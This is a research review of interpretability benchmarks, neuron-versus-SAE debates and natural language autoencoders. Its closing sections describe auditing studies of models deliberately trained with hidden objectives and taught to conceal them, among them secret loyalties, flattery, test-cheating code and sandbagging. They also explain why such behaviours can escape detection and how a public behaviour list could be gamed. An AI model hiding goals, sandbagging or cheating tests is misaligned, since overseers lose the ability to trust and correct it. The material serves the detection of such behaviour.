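Their discussion of SAEs doesn't name SAEBench, AxBench or MIB, although three of them had co-written the SAEBench paper, which criticizes reconstruction scores for much the same reason. The suite and the new strategy probably came from the same dissatisfaction, so the overlap doesn't show that one led to the other. MIB can't have influenced the original decision, because Mueller and colleagues released it a month later.

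Nanda and colleagues are also wary of relying on any fixed test, warning that researchers who optimize too hard for a proxy end up with methods that fit its quirks. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss real deception. They still welcome new datasets and infrastructure that would help others work on proxy tasks.

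The team gave SAEs a lower priority but still considers them a powerful way to find things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representation of which people and places it knows facts about. It released Gemma Scope 2 eighteen days after the strategy. Much of that work was presumably finished by then, but the release shows that a team can prefer the SAE design that SAEBench's results favored while doubting that SAEs deserve so much of the field's effort.

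Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components to understand them fully, but now puts more weight on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly about the models. Models have attacked real people and systems, so investigators need to find out why. Models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Both reasons would apply regardless of benchmark results.

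### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups went back to studying neurons, now defined narrowly as the hidden units of an MLP layer. In January, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier circuit studies had compared SAEs with the wrong baseline. Those studies had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the "neurons". The layer produces this output by multiplying its hidden units by a matrix, which mixes them together, so the output's coordinates have no special meaning.

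Arora, Wu and colleagues compared circuits made of hidden units, output coordinates and SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and "The athletes that the managers like" with "do". Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of output coordinates. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than hidden-unit circuits when the researchers used integrated gradients to find them, but the gap closed with RelP's gradients. About 200 hidden units were then enough to reproduce the behavior almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

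They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The software found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, the example doesn't show that a typical neuron in the circuit is easy to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

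Of the work on neurons, this paper has the clearest connection to shared suites. Arora and Wu, who had led the work on AxBench, cite it and the 113-dataset probing study as evidence that the assumptions behind SAEs have unclear benefits. They also used MIB to check RelP, whose average CMD on Llama was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's. But MIB builds its circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, so this result is evidence for RelP but not for the choice of neurons.

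MIB found that SAE latents are no better than neurons, but its "neurons" are mostly coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units, so the finding gives little support to the return to neurons. SAEBench offers a closer comparison, and it favors SAEs, whose latents scored well above MLP neurons on automated interpretability.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, built its earlier tools on SAEs. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* called SAEs the most successful class of models so far for interpreting other models. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Cammarata took a very different position in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can study neurons directly.

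Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found an early example of superposition in InceptionV1, an image model, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the car information from those neurons. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in versions he trained with ordinary improvements to the architecture.

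Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A neuron can fire positively or negatively, and he appears to count each direction as a separate pole. Another 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4%. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

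Part of this increase probably comes from a different definition of "one job". One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats such changes as reasonable extensions of one idea, but a stricter judge could call them unrelated. He also says that the estimate depends on how many weak activations are counted, and that he included it mainly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

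In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supported the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%.
- Most neurons had either one kind of computational role or one that mattered far more than the others.
- Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
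- When the judge used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating that neuron.

If the model's loss was originally 2.0, a 2.9% increase means it typically gives the right token about 94% of the probability it gave before. That is a small drop on ordinary text, but the average could hide damage to rare behavior. The detection test is also fairly easy, because random text usually has little to do with the neuron's topic. A description like "mentions of Colorado" could do well even if the neuron also fires on mentions of Utah. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to commercial models whose architectures aren't public.

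Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that models are easier to understand than people thought, which makes tests by other groups more important. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

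Shared suites have little visible role in Goodfire's reasoning. Cammarata attributes his change of mind to better tools, newer models and a second look at the old evidence. Tigges and colleagues present their work as continuing earlier neuron studies. One of these is by Arora and Wu, who also worked on AxBench, so that benchmark may have had some indirect influence.

### Neurons in the Anthropic Fellows Program

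On November 23, the Anthropic Fellows Program published two posts that reached similar conclusions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two unrelated inputs, a question about password-cracking software and another about the Gospels. It contributes "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

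*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then compared neurons with other tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Shone and Dunlap were interested in neurons because using them requires no further training or labels.

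The detection result resembles the one that partly led Google DeepMind to do less work on SAEs. But neurons also lost to a trained classifier, so if that were reason enough to drop a method, researchers would have to drop neurons too. Neurons do take less work to use, since they are already in the model, and they avoid the reconstruction error that comes with an SAE.

### Continued work on SAEs

Other researchers kept working on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included the turn-averaged SAE, a new variant from its Fellows Program. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) examines the problem that different training runs can produce different features.

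The strongest new argument for SAEs came in October from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from the assumption that a model builds every activation from a few "atomic" features out of a very large set:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, the columns of $A$ are the features' directions, and $z(x)$ lists their strengths, of which at most $K$ are nonzero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that if the inputs cover enough combinations of features, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ features per input. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least $2K$ features for some inputs.

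Their example is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for it. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", so separate words for trees and sidewalks work better.

They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature still learns the most common ones. The theory therefore makes three predictions, which they tested on two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector) using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents:

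| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger SAEs keep many of the features found by smaller ones | About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE |
| SAEs trained on different texts share features | Pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59% of their features, while PCA mostly shared none and at most 15% |
| Large enough SAEs learn both general and specific features | In three hierarchies, including geography and species, SAEs found the most features at every level with 65,000 or 131,000 latents |

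In some cases, a general feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned in still larger ones. The larger dictionaries in SAEBench had more absorption, but this may also reverse with further growth if those SAEs were too small to represent the general and specific concepts at once. However, Karvonen and colleagues found the same problem in SAEs with up to a million latents, so the recovery in Gemma-2 would have to come at an even larger size or depend on a better choice of sparsity. Results on embedding models may also not carry over to the activations of models that generate text.

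### Descriptions in ordinary language

Another group at Anthropic moved away from both neurons and SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave the first copy a higher reward when the second rebuilt the activation more accurately. The description replaces an SAE's list of active latents.

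The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text behind each activation. This training explained about 30 to 40% of the activations' variance, and further training raised that to between 60 and 80%. The descriptions can include invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, but they usually get the general topic right.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted an alternative to SAEs because an SAE can describe an activation only with entries from a fixed dictionary, its latents can have unpredictable gaps, and someone still has to work out what each latent means. These limits apply to SAEs in general, so a higher-scoring design wouldn't remove them. The researchers judged the new method partly by how well it helped in an auditing task. Most of SAEBench's tests couldn't score it, because it has no latents to count or switch off.

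### How much credit the suites deserve

The suites most clearly influenced choices between similar methods. SAEBench gave researchers a reason to use Matryoshka SAEs, and MIB gave later circuit papers common data and scores. Both suites directly compared the options researchers were choosing between.

Single negative results seem to have done more to turn researchers away from SAEs than shared suites have. Google DeepMind relied mainly on its own experiments and on the Sonnet 4.5 case. The main exception is AxBench, a shared suite that researchers cite as a reason to look beyond SAEs, but the researchers who cite it most clearly are the ones who built it. Similarly, Subhash Kantamneni led the 113-dataset probing study and then co-led the work on natural language autoencoders. Running a comparison may influence the people who run it more than the people who read it, though two cases are too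 few to be sure.

Researchers returned to neurons mostly because of new methods, even though SAEBench's automated interpretability results favored SAEs. RelP made neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits, and AI agents can now write and test descriptions of many neurons.

The suites may also have had a broader influence by making it normal to compare methods with simple baselines. Arora, Wu and colleagues want every new dictionary-learning method to be compared with MLP neurons, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues call baselines crucial for work on new methods. But they credit many earlier critics of the field with making the same points, so the suites may be as much a result of these higher standards as a cause of them.

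## What can these suites not capture?

A shared benchmark needs answers its designers can write down in advance. SAEBench mostly uses labels, and MIB uses fixed tasks, counterfactuals and causal models. Setting the answers in advance makes scores comparable, but it leaves out some of what researchers want from interpretability, such as finding things nobody thought to label.

### Concepts without labels

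Most of SAEBench's tests of concept detection and disentanglement start from a label, such as a profession or a first letter. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that reliable labels exist for only a small part of what a language model represents, so these tests examine a fraction of each SAE's latents. With one latent per task, the 35 sparse probing tasks use at most 35 latents from a 65,000-latent dictionary, and the quality of the rest doesn't affect the score.

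Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input in probing, steering and unlearning tests, where the researcher names it and the method acts on it, and as the output in discovery. The discovered concept can be a familiar one. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on. A test with a label for surprise can't reward anyone for finding this, because the label already gives the answer.

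SAEBench's automated interpretability score partly addresses this limitation because it needs no labels and samples latents from across the dictionary. But it measures only how well a description predicts when a latent fires. A latent for full stops would get the same score as a latent for the possibility that the model is being tested, if their descriptions were equally accurate. Neither suite includes a discovery test, which could compare how many useful hypotheses different methods generate, as the headline study did.

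### What people learn by looking

Karvonen and colleagues also say that their scores may miss insights that researchers gain by examining latents by hand. SAEBench's absorption metric, for example, counts partial absorption only because the team found such cases by inspection. An SAE that made such problems easier to notice would not score higher for it. The suite doesn't measure this benefit partly because a study with human participants is slow, its results depend on who takes part, and it can't be run from a single script in two hours.

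A test would also have to separate correct insights from merely plausible ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by how strongly each latent's activity was associated with the model's output. Setting the top latent to zero hardly changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the problem was general. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where it had any effect, while a linear probe did so in 17–35%. Someone who looks only at when a latent fires could therefore form a convincing but wrong idea of what it does.

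### A faithful circuit can remain unexplained

MIB's circuit track scores which edges a method selects. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges in this kind of graph, so a circuit with 1% of them has more than 300. Such a circuit could reproduce the model's preference for "Mary" almost perfectly even if nobody knew what any of its edges carried. Wang and colleagues' account of the same task also explains what each group of heads does, which makes it more useful to a reader but would not raise their circuit's score on MIB.

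Mueller and colleagues chose this target because they consider locating a mechanism and confirming it by intervention to be a key goal of much of the field. A good location at least narrows down where to look. The concept track goes further by attaching a meaning to part of an activation. However, Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that scoring the two tracks separately leaves out the problem of building circuits from meaningful units. For example, DAS can find where Gemma-2 stores the position of the right answer, but researchers can't use that result directly in a circuit search.

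One way to measure understanding is to check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark that Mueller and colleagues cite, does this. The blogger testingthewaters suggests, as a simple baseline, that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behavior than the prompt alone. For example, "The model is about to write French" explains little if the prompt asked for French.

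### The causal model comes first

In MIB's concept track, researchers submit a location and a featurizer, but the benchmark supplies the causal model. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the network contains the proposed variables. They mainly chose causal models supported by earlier work, but say the tested networks may not contain them in exactly the form they wrote down.

A benchmark may test for a variable that the model doesn't use. In an earlier paper, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm. Suppose one heuristic estimates that 17 + 25 is a little over 40, and another recognizes that numbers ending in 7 and 5 have a sum ending in 2. Together they give 42 without a carry. Even a perfect interpretability method would then fail a test that requires it to find the carry, and a researcher who discovered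 the heuristics would have no way to submit them.

A low score is still useful, since it should make researchers doubt the causal model, although a failed method would produce the same score.

### Short answers and older models

MIB's circuit tasks have one-token answers, such as a name, a number or a letter. The faithfulness formula depends on this because it compares the logit of one right answer with that of one wrong answer. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers doesn't fit this setup. Two runs can reach the same conclusion by different routes, so a token in one run may have no counterpart in the other to patch an activation from. Researchers could study a single step, such as the choice of one number in a calculation, but explaining that step wouldn't explain why the model took the route it did.

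The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. MIB uses GPT-2 small, from 2019, and three other language models from 2024, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. SAEBench relies mainly on Gemma-2-2B, also from 2024. Small open models keep the tests affordable, and outside researchers need access to a model's weights to run them.

There is some evidence that results carry over between model sizes. EAP-IG-inputs did well on all four of MIB's language models, which differ in size by a factor of about 70. But Mueller and colleagues note that GPT-2 small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. In SAEBench, the Matryoshka advantage on spurious correlation removal appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues write that such differences raise the question of whether the metrics themselves depend on scale.

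The suites mostly use ordinary text and tidy templates, while safety researchers often worry most about how a model handles unusual inputs. testingthewaters would like to see interpretability methods tested on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

### Tuning to the test

Researchers who can see a test's examples can keep adjusting a method until it does well on them. MIB's private test set makes this harder, especially for the Mary and John sentences (IOI), where the private examples use new names and objects.

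In Mueller and colleagues' runs, scores were similar on the public and private test sets. On the IOI task, the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs went from 2.01 on public sentences to 2.07 on private ones for GPT-2 small, and from 1.90 to 1.84 for Llama. The organizers of the 2025 competition later reported 1.85 for GPT-2 small on private data, so that model's score varied more between reports than between test sets.

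The other tasks are harder to keep private. ARC is a published dataset, and MIB's four splits of the easy questions total 5,197 questions, about as many as the whole easy set, so someone could probably identify the private ones by elimination. The arithmetic data are almost as easy to reconstruct, because they come from a list of all pairs of one- and two-digit numbers in six templates. There is no sign that anyone has done this.

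Even a completely secret test set wouldn't prevent researchers from tuning to the format, because the private examples use the same tasks, models and scoring formulas as the public ones. For instance, a method designed to make circuits overshoot the full model would raise CPR on both. A team could also upload many versions and keep the one with the best private score, which would gradually fit the method to the private data. Showing that an improvement is more general requires new tasks and models, which is why Mueller and colleagues intend to keep extending MIB. SAEBench has no private test set, and researchers run its tests themselves on public data.

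### Finding a planted behavior

In auditing tests, by contrast, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and then ask an investigator, who doesn't know what it is, to find it. The researchers can mark the answer as right or wrong, but the investigator still has to discover the concept.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind game in which four teams of researchers looked for a model's hidden objective, and three of them found it. Games with people are hard to repeat because nobody can play again after learning the answer, so later tests use AI agents as investigators.

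Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a test in May 2026 for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from the earlier research. Its developers had first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, including chocolate in recipes and not telling users to see a doctor. The developers then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

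Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target with different sets of tools. It won only if its report established that the target knew about these preferences as documented biases of reward models, so noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

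NLAs helped the agents find that motive but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data, but not of agents that could search only the first-stage documents, which quickly found the fictional study by searching for "reward model". Agents with all the data did worse than agents with only the first-stage documents because they tended to search the later data first. The score therefore depends partly on how the investigator searches.

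The comparison with SAEs also favored NLAs in some ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on generic text, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, which had already learned about the fictional study. The NLA's output could therefore have come from its own weights instead of the activation. NLAs trained at a later layer started from the same target but never mentioned reward models, so the activation does seem to matter. But the researchers had picked the successful layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, a hint that someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

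### AuditBench

A single target can't show whether a tool works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any in MIB. The targets cover 14 behaviors, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and skepticism about AI regulation. The researchers taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

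The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every target and tool. These are some of the overall results:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion outside the chat format, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
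| Having the target write the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

"Generated prompts" means that a separate model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. The three best tools don't use the target's activations. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on targets with the stronger training.

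SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, but they did help with one that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this skepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE that showed features for AI governance. Other tools did better still, with up to 15 successes. This target was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the result may slightly overstate how well the tools work.

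A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a plain text-completion tool, the agents never used it. A poor result may therefore reflect a weak agent, and a better agent could change the ranking.

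### What auditing tests miss

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behavior in directly, and that such narrow training changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this property to find the behaviors in AuditBench. It subtracts the original model's weights from the trained model's and splits the difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

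$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Keeping only the largest part of the change isolates the planted behavior, so the change is highly concentrated. This is partly because Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behaviors with LoRA at rank 64, which could add at most 64 such parts to each weight matrix. Training the targets not to confess then added further changes. A behavior that emerged gradually throughout training might be much more spread out, and there might be no earlier model without it to subtract.

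In AuditBench, agents' success depends heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which type is most like a natural problem. The target in the NLA test was trained partly on documents, the method that made AuditBench's targets easier to audit, so NLAs might do less well on targets trained in other ways.

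The kind of behavior matters as well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which access to models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Tools that don't look inside a model might therefore lose their lead on other behaviors.

Auditing tests share some limits with the suites. They score only the planted answer, so an agent gets no credit for discovering a real flaw in the underlying Llama model. They also don't measure whether anyone understands how the network produces the behavior, so they can't replace MIB for researchers who study mechanisms.

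Tuning to the test could be an even bigger problem, because the list of 14 behaviors is public. An agent that had memorized it could guess ten of the behaviors without investigating and be right 71% of the time (10 of 14), which is better than the best tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the earlier auditing game. Models without such knowledge will be harder to find as newer ones are trained on text about these benchmarks.

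Problems that nobody planted provide a more realistic test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The discovery was useful, but one success doesn't show how often NLA descriptions help find real faults, or whether a simpler method would have found this one.
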